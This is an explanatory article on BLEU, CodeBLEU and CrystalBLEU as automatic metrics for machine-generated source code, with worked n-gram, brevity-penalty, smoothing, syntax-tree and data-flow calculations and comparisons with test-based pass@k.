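# BLEU, CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU as measures of generated source code quality

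## Why generated code is compared with a reference program

BLEU, CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU are automatic metrics for machine-generated source code. Each compares the generated program with a known-good program for the same task and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100. BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, where it compares a machine's sentence with a human translator's. CodeBLEU (2020) and CrystalBLEU (2022) adapt it to programming languages. Researchers use the scores mainly to rank systems. If one system gets 34 on a test set and another gets 31, they usually conclude that the first writes better code. Much of the literature on these metrics is about whether that conclusion is justified.

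Code generation systems write code from a description, translate it from another programming language, or repair it. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) tested CodeBLEU on all three tasks. The test set for writing Java methods from documentation has 2,000 items, the one for translating Java into C# has 1,000, and the two for fixing buggy Java functions have 5,835 and 6,545. Every new version of a model produces a new output for each item, which is too much code for people to read each time.

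### The basic terms, on one line of code

The candidate is the generated program being scored, and the reference is the program known to be correct. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives a short example in which the reference is `if (b == true)` and the candidate is `if (b)`, where `b` is a Boolean variable.

A token is the smallest unit of code that a metric compares, such as a name, a keyword, an operator or a bracket. The reference, `if (b == true)`, has six tokens (`if`, `(`, `b`, `==`, `true`, `)`), and the candidate, `if (b)`, has four. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Two of the candidate's three 2-grams, `if (` and `( b`, occur in the reference, but `b )` does not. One of its two 3-grams occurs in the reference, and its only 4-gram, the whole line, does not. BLEU combines the shares of matching n-grams of different lengths into one number.

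Code also has structure that a sequence of tokens doesn't show. The abstract syntax tree (AST) represents a program's grammatical structure. Both lines have an if-statement at the top of the tree, but below it the reference has a comparison with two operands and the candidate has only a variable name. The data flow shows which variable each variable's value comes from. If the line before is `b = x > 0;`, the value of `b` comes from `x` in both versions, since the constant `true` adds no variable. The two programs therefore have the same data flow, slightly different syntax trees and visibly different tokens.

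A program is functionally correct if it behaves as required. Here both lines take the same branch for every value of `b`, so if the reference is correct, the candidate is too. Any similarity score below the maximum would then penalize the candidate even though it is correct.

### Four ways to score an output

Programmers can read and grade generated code. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) describes expert assessment as the most reliable method, but limited by the time it takes. For *Out of the BLEU* (2022), Evtikhiev and Sokolov asked 16 programmers to grade 2,860 snippets, mostly single lines of Python, from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Each model-written snippet got about 4.5 grades. They wanted the outputs of 85 models for their statistics, so they built most of these "models" by mixing the graded answers of five real ones.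 Using 85 independent models would have meant labeling more than 40,000 snippets at least three times each. Some researchers now use a language model as the grader, which scales better than human grading, though *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) warns of the judge's biases and of the heavy computation needed for large evaluations.

Exact match is the share of candidates identical to their reference. It takes almost no computation, and a candidate that passes is as good as the reference. But a correct candidate scores zero if it is written differently from the reference, and on longer programs nearly every candidate scores zero. In *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation*, Ling and colleagues (2016) trained systems to write the classes that implement cards from the trading card games Magic: The Gathering and Hearthstone. All five of their baseline systems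 had an exact match of 0.0% on both games, and their own system reached 4.8% and 4.5%. Exact match therefore could not distinguish between the baselines, while their BLEU scores on the Magic cards ranged from 33.8 to 54.9.

Partial credit of this sort is the main attraction of a similarity metric. The metric needs only one reference per task, and the generated code does not have to work. BLEU and CrystalBLEU accept fragments and code that does not compile, in any language, while CodeBLEU also needs a parser and a keyword list for each language. But code can resemble the reference in parts that are not specific to the task. On the Hearthstone cards, the baseline with the highest BLEU, 62.5, looked up the most similar card in the training data and returned that card's code. Almost all Hearthstone classes have the same outline, so the code for the wrong card still looks a lot like the code for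 the right one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. A large and complex space of programs does the same thing as any given reference, and matching against one of them cannot account for the rest.

Running the candidate on test cases avoids that objection. Chen and colleagues also point out that developers judge code this way. However, someone has to write the tests first. Chen and colleagues published HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They also had to build a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a faulty or malicious program cannot damage the host computer or send data out. Evtikhiev and Sokolov note that every new language or domain needs its own hand-made test set.

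Tests are also silent about near misses. For the task "Get rid of None values in dictionary d", Evtikhiev and Sokolov show two failing answers:

- `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`
- `list(d.values())`

Both lines fail every test, but a programmer could fix the `print` line in seconds by removing a stray bracket and slightly narrowing the filter, while the other line is of no use.

A passing result is only as reliable as the tests. HumanEval+, a later version of HumanEval, has an average of 774.8 tests per problem, according to *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024). But *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks, which found that 84.2% were created without regard to how much of the program their tests cover.

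### pass@k

The usual way to report test results is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. It goes back to Kulal and colleagues, who let their system try up to 100 versions of a program per problem and so raised its success rate from about a quarter to 44.7%. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but Chen and colleagues found that the result varies too much from run to run. They generate a larger number n of programs for each problem, count the c that pass, and compute

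$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs, drawn without replacement from the n, all fail. The benchmark result is the average over all problems. With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ underestimates pass@k on average. In this example, it gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, about 0.83, for pass@5.

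The result depends heavily on k. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Ghosh Paul and colleagues doubt that the higher figure means much to users, who don't normally run a model many times on the same request.

### Scores for systems and scores for snippets

A snippet-level score is for a single candidate. A corpus-level score, the kind in most results tables, is for a system's output on a whole test set. BLEU adds up the matching n-grams over all candidates before dividing, so its corpus-level score is not the mean of its snippet-level scores. If a short candidate has 2 of its 4 n-grams in its reference and a long candidate has 90 of 100, the mean of the two shares is 0.70. The pooled share is 92 out of 104, or 0.88, because the long candidate contributes most of the n-grams.

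Two systems with the same corpus-level score can differ greatly in usefulness. Evtikhiev and Sokolov imagine one system whose answers all have a BLEU of 50 and another whose answers score 100 half of the time and 0 otherwise. An answer with a BLEU of about 50 can be worthless. In their data, one answer to the task of concatenating the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c' was `set(['a','b','b'])`, which concatenates nothing but has a BLEU of 48.09. The uneven system is arguably better because it delivers perfect code in half of the cases. Snippet-level scores would show the difference, but validating them against human judgment requires many grades. Evtikhiev and Sokolov accept an estimate from earlier research that a stable human score takes at least 15 grades per snippet. They had between four and five, so they kept to the corpus level.

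Researchers check a metric by computing the correlation between its scores and an independent judgement of the same programs, such as programmers' ratings or test results. The correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when better programs tend to get higher scores, negative when they tend to get lower ones, and near 0 when the scores are little or no guide to quality. Three versions are common. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks instead of values. Kendall's is the number of pairs of programs that the metric and the independent judgement order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs (tied values need a correction).

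If programmers rate four programs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 10, 20, 30 and 90, the order is the same, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1. Pearson's is 0.90 because the scores don't rise in a straight line. If the metric swaps the top two programs and gives 10, 20, 90 and 30, Spearman's coefficient falls to 0.80 and Kendall's to 0.67. None of the three depends on the scale of the scores, so a metric that gave every program half the score it deserved would still correlate perfectly with merit. A coefficient computed over four systems uses only four data points, even if thousands of snippets went into the systems' scores. A metric can also rank systems well but single snippets badly.

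### From machine translation to test suites

Kishore Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002, and researchers who treated code generation as a kind of translation adopted it in the 2010s. *CrystalBLEU* attributes its spread to practicality, since BLEU is easy to compute for any programming language and allows automated evaluation at scale. Ling and colleagues used it in 2016 to measure how close wrong answers were to the reference. They knew that correct code need not match the reference, but left running the code to future work, partly because game cards with random or conditional effects are hard to test. A year later, Rabinovich, Stern and Klein (2017) reported exact match and BLEU again in *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* so that readers could compare their results with Ling's. Kulal and colleagues ran the programs instead in 2019. CodeBLEU followed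 in 2020 as an attempt to improve similarity scoring. HumanEval and its version of pass@k appeared in 2021, and the move to tests was already under way when CrystalBLEU was published in October 2022. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard for code generation benchmarks. Where CodeBLEU still appears, it is often a secondary figure, as in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026).

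### Similarity and quality

Good code is correct, fast enough, secure and readable. None of the three scores measures speed, security or readability directly. They measure how similar a candidate is to one reference program, whatever faults that program has. A candidate that copies a slow reference gets a full score, while one that uses a faster algorithm loses points. Security can depend on a single token. In C, a loop that runs while `i <= n` instead of `i < n` may read past the end of an array, yet most of the program's n-grams stay the same. BLEU also falls by the same amount whether a candidate's variable names are worse than the reference's or better.

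A model can achieve a high pass@k with code that is slow, insecure or unreadable. Ghosh Paul and colleagues add that tests written in advance catch what a program fails to do, but not anything extra it does, such as something malicious. They also cite a study of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which Ziegler and colleagues found that productivity gains depended less on whether a suggestion was correct than on whether it was a useful starting point. A useful starting point may well resemble the finished program. If so, a similarity score could measure something that a pass-or-fail result misses, but that is a guess about how programmers work, and only data from programmers can support it.

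## How BLEU is computed on source code

Researchers compute BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) on code with the formula that Papineni and colleagues devised for translations, using code tokens in place of words. A scoring script splits the candidate and the reference into tokens. For each n-gram length from one to four tokens, it calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in the reference. It then averages the four shares and lowers the average if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

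A function that adds two integers is enough to follow the arithmetic:

```
Reference:    int add ( int a , int b ) { return a + b ; }
Candidate A:  int add ( int a , int b ) { return a - b ; }
Candidate B:  int add ( int x , int y ) { return x + y ; }
```

Each line has 16 tokens, separated by spaces. Candidate A subtracts where it should add, so it is wrong. Candidate B renames the two parameters but does the same thing as the reference.

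### Counting and clipping

A line of 16 tokens contains 16 1-grams, 15 2-grams, 14 3-grams and 13 4-grams. Candidate A's minus sign belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, and none of these occur in the reference. Its precisions are therefore 15/16, 13/15, 11/14 and 9/13. Candidate B has four changed tokens spread over the line, which break up nearly all the longer sequences. Its precisions are 12/16, 7/15, 3/14 and 1/13. The only 4-gram it shares with the reference is `int add ( int`.

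These are clipped precisions, in which an n-gram counts as a match at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Clipping makes no difference to candidates A and B, but it matters when a model repeats itself. Suppose a model fails to stop and prints the whole reference function twice. All 32 tokens occur in the reference, so without clipping the 1-gram precision would be 32/32 and BLEU would be 0.95. With clipping, only 16 of the 32 tokens count, and BLEU falls to 0.47. (The doubled code would not even compile in C, which forbids defining the same function twice.)

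In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) removed or replaced the parts of BLEU one at a time and checked how well each variant agreed with human rankings of translations. Removing clipping lowered Kendall's coefficient only from 0.212 to 0.210 on 10,278 sentence pairs. The effect was presumably this small because few of the translations contained long repetitions.

The denominator of each precision is the number of n-grams in the candidate. The formula in Evtikhiev and Sokolov's appendix uses the number in the reference instead, which would give recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate covers. But their scores come from a standard implementation that divides by the candidate's count.

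### Averaging the four precisions

BLEU combines the precisions with a geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. For candidate A this is

$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{13}{15}\cdot\frac{11}{14}\cdot\frac{9}{13}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.82$$

and for candidate B it is about 0.28. The wrong program scores almost three times as high as the correct one.

Papineni and colleagues used n-grams of several lengths because single words mostly show whether a translation has the right content, while longer sequences show whether it reads fluently. On code, 1-grams show whether the candidate has the same names and operators as the reference, and longer n-grams show whether they come in the same order. Precision falls quickly as n grows, so the 1-gram value would dominate an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean gives more weight to the low values. With an arithmetic mean, candidate A would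 stay at 0.82, but candidate B would rise to 0.38.

In translation, Song and colleagues found that an arithmetic mean agreed slightly better than the geometric mean with human rankings of single sentences (0.229 against 0.212), and that shorter n-grams also helped. For whole documents, all the variants they tried performed about equally well. None of these changes would put candidate B ahead of candidate A, because A has the higher precision at every n-gram length. Even with 1-grams alone, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.75.

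### The brevity penalty

Precision measures how much of the candidate is in the reference, but not how much of the reference is missing from the candidate. The fragment `return a + b ;` has perfect precisions of 5/5, 4/4, 3/3 and 2/2, although it lacks the function's name, parameters and braces. Recall would show the gap. However, Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for several references per sentence, each with its own choice of words, and no good translation contains the words of all of them. They used a brevity penalty instead. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference, the full formula is

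$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\ln p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

where pₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n, and the exponential of the averaged logarithms is the geometric mean again. The fragment has 5 tokens and the reference has 16, so its penalty is e^(1−16/5) = e^(−2.2), or 0.11.

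| Candidate | Correct? | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (`-` for `+`) | no | 15/16 | 13/15 | 11/14 | 9/13 | 1 | 0.82 |
| B (renamed) | yes | 12/16 | 7/15 | 3/14 | 1/13 | 1 | 0.28 |
| `return a + b ;` | incomplete | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The brevity penalty is small for candidates slightly shorter than the reference and large for much shorter ones. A candidate with 90% of the reference's length keeps 89% of its score, and one with half the length keeps 37%.

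BLEU has no counterpart to the brevity penalty for candidates that are too long. Extra tokens lower the score only through precision, by adding n-grams to the denominators without adding matches. Suppose a candidate matches the reference except for an unused variable, `int c = 0 ;`, before the return statement. It has 21 tokens, so its brevity penalty is 1. Its precisions are 16/21, 14/20, 12/19 and 10/18, and its BLEU is 0.66. Clipping has a small effect here because the candidate has one more `int` and one more semicolon than the reference. BLEU also penalizes missing and extra code differently. The first eight tokens of the reference score 0.37 on their own, while the whole reference printed twice scores 0.47.

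### Scoring a whole test set

For a corpus-level score, the script sums the lengths and n-gram counts of all the programs, then applies a single brevity penalty. Papineni and colleagues wanted to allow some freedom in the length of individual sentences, since with a separate penalty for each sentence, one missing word in a short sentence would lower the score a lot.

A long candidate can therefore cancel the brevity penalty for a short one. Suppose a test set has two items, both with the addition function as the reference. For one item, the system prints the function twice (BLEU 0.47), and for the other it prints only `return a + b ;` (BLEU 0.11). The mean of the two snippet-level scores is 0.29. But together the candidates have 37 tokens and the references have 32, so the corpus-level brevity penalty is 1. The pooled precisions are 21/37, 19/35, 17/33 and 15/31, which gives a corpus-level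 BLEU of 0.53. This is higher than the score of either output, although neither is usable.

The difference is usually smaller. Candidates A and B have a BLEU of 0.57 when pooled as a test set, while the mean of their separate scores is 0.55. Still, averaging snippet-level scores and pooling the counts produce different quantities, and papers report both as BLEU.

Averaging sentence scores isn't necessarily worse than pooling. In *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, Chen and Cherry (2014) averaged sentence scores, weighting each by the length of its reference. For translations into English, Pearson's correlation with human judgement of the systems was up to 0.766, compared with 0.720 for pooled BLEU, but the rank correlation stayed at 0.887. On that evidence, the choice affects the size of the gaps between systems more than their order.

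### What carries over from translation to code

BLEU is still quick to compute on code, needs only a tokenizer for each language, and works on incomplete programs. If a model leaves out the closing brace of the addition function, the other 15 tokens match perfectly and the brevity penalty is e^(1−16/15), so BLEU is 0.94. A compiler would reject this program. The score is a reasonable measure of how close the model came, since adding one character repairs the code, but it is badly misleading about whether the code works, especially next to candidate B's 0.28.

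### Names, order and single tokens

In a translation, usually only a small set of synonyms is right for a given word, but names in code are mostly arbitrary. A programmer can rename every local variable without changing what the program does, yet such renaming accounts for candidate B's entire loss in BLEU. BLEU can also score worse code higher because its names match the reference. *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis* (2021) compares two models' outputs for a method that reads from a file. The clearly worse output has a BLEU of 25.11 and the better one 19.07, because the worse one happens to use variable names from the reference. This happened often in the paper's experiments.

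Differences in naming are the easiest of these problems to reduce. Evtikhiev and Sokolov suggest renaming all variables in both programs by order of appearance before scoring. Candidate B would then be identical to the reference and score 1, while candidate A would stay at 0.82. This does not work for names defined elsewhere, such as those of library functions, because a different name there usually means a different operation.

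A change in token order lowers BLEU whether or not it changes what the code does. Suppose a candidate returns `b + a` instead of `a + b`. It has all 16 tokens of the reference, but four of its 2-grams, five of its 3-grams and five of its 4-grams no longer match, so its BLEU is 0.73. The candidate is still correct, because addition gives the same result in either order. If the reference instead returns `a - b` and the candidate returns `b - a`, the counts and the score are the same, but the candidate is wrong. Whole statements raise the same problem. Two assignments can change places if neither uses the other's result, but n-gram counts don't show whether one does.

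Natural language tolerates small changes better than code does. Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020), in *Code to Comment "Translation"*, point out that replacing `+` with `*` and a 0 with a 1 can turn a sum into a factorial. The effect of a single wrong token on BLEU depends on its position and the program's length, not on what the token does. The minus sign in candidate A is far enough from both ends of the line to affect ten n-grams. If the only error were `void` in place of `int` at the start, the function could not return a result, but the error would affect only one n-gram of each length and BLEU would be 0.93. In a function of 200 distinct tokens, one wrong operator near the middle would leave BLEU at 0.99.

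Machine-level code has the same problem. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied decompilers, which translate compiled programs back into a higher-level form. They describe how a decompiler might mistake `lea`, a processor instruction that computes an address, for one that reads memory at that address. This error changes the program's behavior but hardly changes its text, so the score stays high. Conversely, a compiler's optimizer can rewrite a program so thoroughly that the new version gets a low score even though it is equivalent.

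Most tasks have many valid solutions. A candidate that first stores the sum in a variable, with `int s = a + b ; return s ;` as the function body, is just as correct as the reference but has a BLEU of 0.58. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) found BLEU scores from 0.5 to 1.0 among translated methods that human judges had given full marks, partly because the translations used a different code structure.

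Finally, some matches have little to do with the task. Three of candidate B's seven matching 2-grams are `) {`, `{ return` and `; }`, which are common in C and Java programs. CrystalBLEU discards trivially shared n-grams like these.

### How the tokenizer changes the score

The example assumed that every bracket, comma and operator is a separate token. Programmers do not type code that way, and a script that simply splits the text at spaces gets different tokens. In ordinary formatting, the reference is

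```
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
```

Splitting at spaces gives 11 tokens, among them `add(int`, `a,` and `b;`. Candidate A then has precisions of 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 5/8, and its BLEU drops from 0.82 to 0.74. Candidate B's parameter names merge with the adjacent punctuation, and none of its 3-grams or 4-grams match, so its BLEU drops from 0.28 to 0. Splitting at spaces also makes the score depend on layout. A candidate with `a+b` would match fewer n-grams in a reference with `a + b`, though the compiler treats the two alike.

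Gros and colleagues give a similar example from code comments, comparing "calls function foo()" with "uses function foo()". Treating `foo`, `(` and `)` as three tokens instead of one raises the score by more than 15 points under one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another.

A more elaborate tokenizer can also be wrong for the material. SacreBLEU, a widely used BLEU implementation, separates punctuation from words by default, which suits ordinary prose. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) tested it on glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as `HAMBURG1*`. The default tokenizer split off the asterisks and a dollar sign, turning a candidate of 7 glosses into 11 tokens. The detached asterisks matched those in the reference, and BLEU was 25.61, compared with 10.18 when the tokenizer was switched off. Source code is at least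 as full of symbols as these glosses.

The obvious way to tokenize code is with a lexer, which splits a program according to the rules of its language. Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues (2021) used a Java tokenizer and the tokenizer from Python's standard library for *AVATAR*, a collection of programming problems with solutions in Java and Python. They also removed comments, which would otherwise have counted as part of the program. Ignoring case, a common option in translation, is risky on code because many languages treat `List` and `list` as different names.

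### How smoothing changes the score

Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, it is zero if any one of the four precisions is zero, however high the other three are. This rarely matters for a whole test set, since some candidate will almost certainly have a matching 4-gram. It matters a great deal for single snippets, especially short ones. Every 4-gram in a seven-token line includes the fourth token, so a candidate can get the other six tokens right and still score zero, as Evtikhiev and Sokolov note.

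Candidate A's bug gives a BLEU of 0.82 when the whole function is scored. If only the line with the bug is scored, with `return a + b ;` as the reference and `return a - b ;` as the candidate, the precisions are 4/5, 2/4, 0/3 and 0/2, and BLEU is 0 because two of the precisions are 0.

Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values. Chen and Cherry compared seven ways of doing this. The method in the official scoring script of the US standards institute, NIST, replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on. For `return a - b ;` the last two precisions become (1/2)/3 and (1/4)/2, and BLEU becomes

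$$\left(\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.30$$

Other methods give quite different results for the same line. The table also includes the renamed line `return x + y ;`, which would be correct in a function whose parameters are `x` and `y`.

| Smoothing method | `return a - b ;` | `return x + y ;` |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Replace each zero count with 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
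| Replace successive zero counts with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Add 1 to matches and totals for 2-grams and longer | 0.45 | 0.32 |

In Chen and Cherry's tests on translations into English, smoothing raised the Kendall correlation between sentence-level BLEU and human judgement from 0.165 to between 0.224 and 0.236, depending on the method. The seven methods thus ranked translations about equally well, but the table shows that they can give very different scores, so two snippet-level scores are comparable only if both come from the same method. None of the methods in the table scores the renamed line higher than the faulty one.

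An arithmetic mean would avoid the problem without smoothing, because a zero would lower the average without making it zero. The faulty line would score 0.33. Song and colleagues found that, for single sentences, an unsmoothed arithmetic mean agreed with human rankings slightly better than a smoothed one.

### How additional references change the score

BLEU accepts any number of references. It counts an n-gram as a match up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one of them. More references mean more possible matches, so scores rise. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) reports that one system's English-to-Finnish translations scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

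Test sets for code usually have only one reference per task. CoNaLa, the collection of short Python tasks that Evtikhiev and Sokolov used, has 500 references for the 472 tasks in its test set, so at most 28 tasks have more than one. Adding references could help BLEU credit more of a task's valid solutions. If candidate B's text were added to the addition task as a second reference, candidate B would score 1 and candidate A would still score 0.82.

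But BLEU lets a candidate take its n-grams from different references, and on code that can go wrong. Consider this candidate for the same task:

```
int add ( int a , int b ) { return x + y ; }
```

It declares `a` and `b` but adds the undeclared variables `x` and `y`, so it does not compile. Its first half matches the original reference and its second half matches the added one. The sequence from `b` to the first `x` is five tokens long, and BLEU compares at most four tokens at a time, so no n-gram contains both. Every n-gram occurs in one of the two references, and the broken program gets a perfect BLEU score of 1.

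Scoring the candidate against each reference separately and keeping the highest score prevents this mixture. The broken program would then score 0.71. Ahmad and colleagues did this with up to five solutions per problem. When a problem had more than five, they kept the ones that differed most from each other to cover a wider range of valid programs. Even five solutions cover only a few of the programs that would work.

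Adding references does not necessarily improve the metric. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that, for translation, BLEU with several references correlated no better with human judgement than BLEU with one. Extra references might still help with code, because two algorithms for the same task differ more than a sentence and its paraphrase do, but the translation result is a reason not to assume this.

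### Reporting a BLEU score

Post scored the same system's output in 12 translation directions and changed only how the text was processed. Common tokenization choices moved the score by 0.5 to 1.8 points, more than many of the improvements that papers report. He concluded that BLEU is a family of metrics rather than a single one. Some translation systems also replace rare words with a placeholder, and a researcher who accidentally does the same to the reference creates artificial matches. In English-to-Finnish, this raised the score from 22.2 to 25.4. The same mistake can happen with a code model that replaces rare identifiers or string constants with placeholders.

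Post also tried to find out which settings seven well-known translation papers had used, and for four of them he could not tell. He wrote SacreBLEU to address this problem. It downloads the reference translations for standard test sets, so that users do not have to process them by hand, and applies its own tokenizer to both the references and the system output. It then prints a short string to publish with the score, which records the treatment of case, the number of references, the smoothing method, the test set, the tokenizer and the software version. *TensorBLEU* (2025) still describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

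Research on code has been less uniform in how it computes BLEU. Gros and colleagues found five implementations in earlier work on generating comments for code. Three averaged snippet-level scores, each using a different smoothing method, and two pooled n-gram counts across the corpus without smoothing. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) also warns that such variants can give different scores to the same generated summary.

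SacreBLEU alone does not solve this for programs, because its standard test sets and default tokenizer are for human languages. A researcher can split the code with a lexer first and turn off the built-in tokenizer. The version string then shows that SacreBLEU did no tokenization, but not which lexer prepared the text or whether it removed comments and renamed variables. The paper has to state those choices separately for others to reproduce the score.

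## What CodeBLEU adds: keywords, syntax trees and data flow

BLEU treats a program as a row of tokens that all matter equally. Ren and colleagues gave three reasons why this suits code badly. A natural language has a huge vocabulary, while a programming language has a few reserved words that deserve more weight than the rest. People mostly read sentences from left to right, but a compiler turns a program into a tree. And words are often ambiguous, whereas an instruction has one fixed meaning, which makes it possible to compare what programs do with their data. CodeBLEU keeps BLEU and adds one score for each of these points:

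$$\text{CodeBLEU} = w_1\,\text{BLEU} + w_2\,M_{\text{key}} + w_3\,M_{\text{tree}} + w_4\,M_{\text{flow}}$$

M_key is a keyword-weighted version of BLEU, M_tree compares syntax trees, and M_flow compares data flow. Each of the four weights is 0.25 by default. Ren and colleagues regard the keyword and tree scores as measures of grammatical correctness and the data-flow score as a measure of logical correctness.

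The 2019 study of code migration proposed a metric that used program structure before CodeBLEU did, called RUBY. According to Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, RUBY compares the dependency graphs of the two programs. If it cannot build the graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if that fails too, it compares the token sequences by edit distance. A RUBY score therefore comes from a single representation of the code, while CodeBLEU always takes a weighted average of four scores. A fault that only one component can detect lowers the CodeBLEU total by no more than that component's weight.

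### Keywords count five times as much

The weighted match uses only 1-grams. A keyword has weight 5 and every other token has weight 1:

$$M_{\text{key}} = \text{BP}\cdot\frac{\sum_t \mu(t)\cdot\text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(t)}{\sum_t \mu(t)\cdot\text{Count}(t)}$$

The sums run over the distinct tokens t in the candidate. μ(t) is the token's weight, Count is how often it occurs in the candidate, Count_clip is how many of those occurrences match the reference after clipping, and BP is BLEU's brevity penalty. The keywords include type names such as `int` and `double`, along with words like `public` and `return`.

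Four of the addition function's 16 tokens are keywords (`int` three times and `return` once), so the total weight is 4 × 5 + 12 = 32. Candidate A, which subtracts, has one wrong token of weight 1 and gets 31/32, or 0.97. Candidate B, which renames the parameters, has four such tokens and gets 28/32, or 0.88. Both score higher than their plain 1-gram precisions of 0.94 and 0.75 because all their keywords match. The values here and in the next four subsections are hand calculations from the paper's definitions, not the output of a script.

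If the only mistake were `void` in place of the first `int`, the score would be 27/32, or 0.84. One wrong keyword thus lowers the score more than candidate B's four changed names do, which is reasonable here because `void` breaks the function and the new names are harmless.

But keywords are also the easiest tokens to get right. Consider a function for a different task:

```
int div ( int p , int q ) { return p / q ; }
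```

The candidate has no 4-gram in common with the reference, so its unsmoothed BLEU is 0. Ten of its 16 tokens match, giving a 1-gram precision of 0.63. Keyword weighting raises this to 26/32, or 0.81, because two of the most common keywords in C make up most of the weighted total.

*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) restates the formula with the same fivefold weight but puts the clipped count in both the numerator and the denominator. As written, this makes every precision 1, so it is presumably a mistake.

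### Matching syntax trees

For the tree match, Ren and colleagues parse both programs with tree-sitter, an open-source parsing tool with grammars for many languages. The leaves of the resulting trees are single tokens, such as names, operators and brackets. Ren and colleagues remove all the leaves because they want to compare structure, and names are not part of it. With tree-sitter's C grammar, this is what remains of the addition function:

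```
translation unit (the whole file)
  function definition
    function declarator
      parameter list
        parameter declaration
        parameter declaration
    compound statement (the part in braces)
      return statement
        binary expression
```

Each of these nodes, together with everything below it, is a subtree, so the function has nine subtrees. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate:

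$$M_{\text{tree}} = \frac{\text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(T_{\text{cand}})}{\text{Count}(T_{\text{ref}})}$$

Candidate A matches all nine subtrees because subtraction and addition are both binary expressions. Candidate B also matches all nine because its new names were in the leaves. Both get a tree match of 1.

This is a clear improvement on BLEU for candidate B, but the result is less favorable for a correct candidate with a different structure, such as the version that first stores the sum in a variable (`int s = a + b ; return s ;`). That version still has the function declarator, the parameter list, both parameter declarations and the binary expression. But its return statement no longer contains the binary expression, so the subtrees for the return statement, compound statement, function definition and translation unit don't match. The tree match is 5/9, or 0.56, about the same as the candidate's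 BLEU of 0.58.

One difference can therefore count several times, and more often the deeper it is in the tree. If a candidate calls a library function in place of `a + b`, it fails to match the binary expression and the four larger subtrees around it, so it scores 4/9. An unused variable declared at the start of the body changes only the three outermost subtrees, so the score is 6/9. Depth has little to do with how serious a mistake is, and the lower-scoring library call might well return the right sum.

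A wrong type lowers the tree match only if it changes the kind of node in the tree. Tree-sitter's Java grammar has one kind of node for `int` and `long` and another for `float` and `double`, so writing `float` instead of `int` lowers the match, but writing `long` instead of `int` does not.

### Matching data flow

Ren and colleagues introduce the data-flow match with the example of a function that computes the mean of an array. The candidate differs from the reference only in its last statement, which is `return x` instead of `return y`, so its result comes from a different variable and is wrong. Its BLEU is still 95.47, and its tree match is 100.

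The data-flow match records such links, one for each occurrence of a variable. It uses a representation from GraphCodeBERT, a code model that several of the same researchers published in 2020. The scoring script then replaces the names with `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, in order of appearance, and ignores where in the program each link occurs. The addition function has four links:

```
var_0 comes from nothing   (parameter a)
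var_1 comes from nothing   (parameter b)
var_0 comes from var_0     (a in the return statement)
var_1 comes from var_1     (b in the return statement)
```

The score is again a share of what the reference contains:

$$M_{\text{flow}} = \frac{\text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(DF_{\text{cand}})}{\text{Count}(DF_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here DF stands for the links in each program. Candidate B's `x` and `y` become `var_0` and `var_1`, so all four of its links match. Candidate A's links don't include the operation that combines the two values, so they match too, and both candidates get 1.

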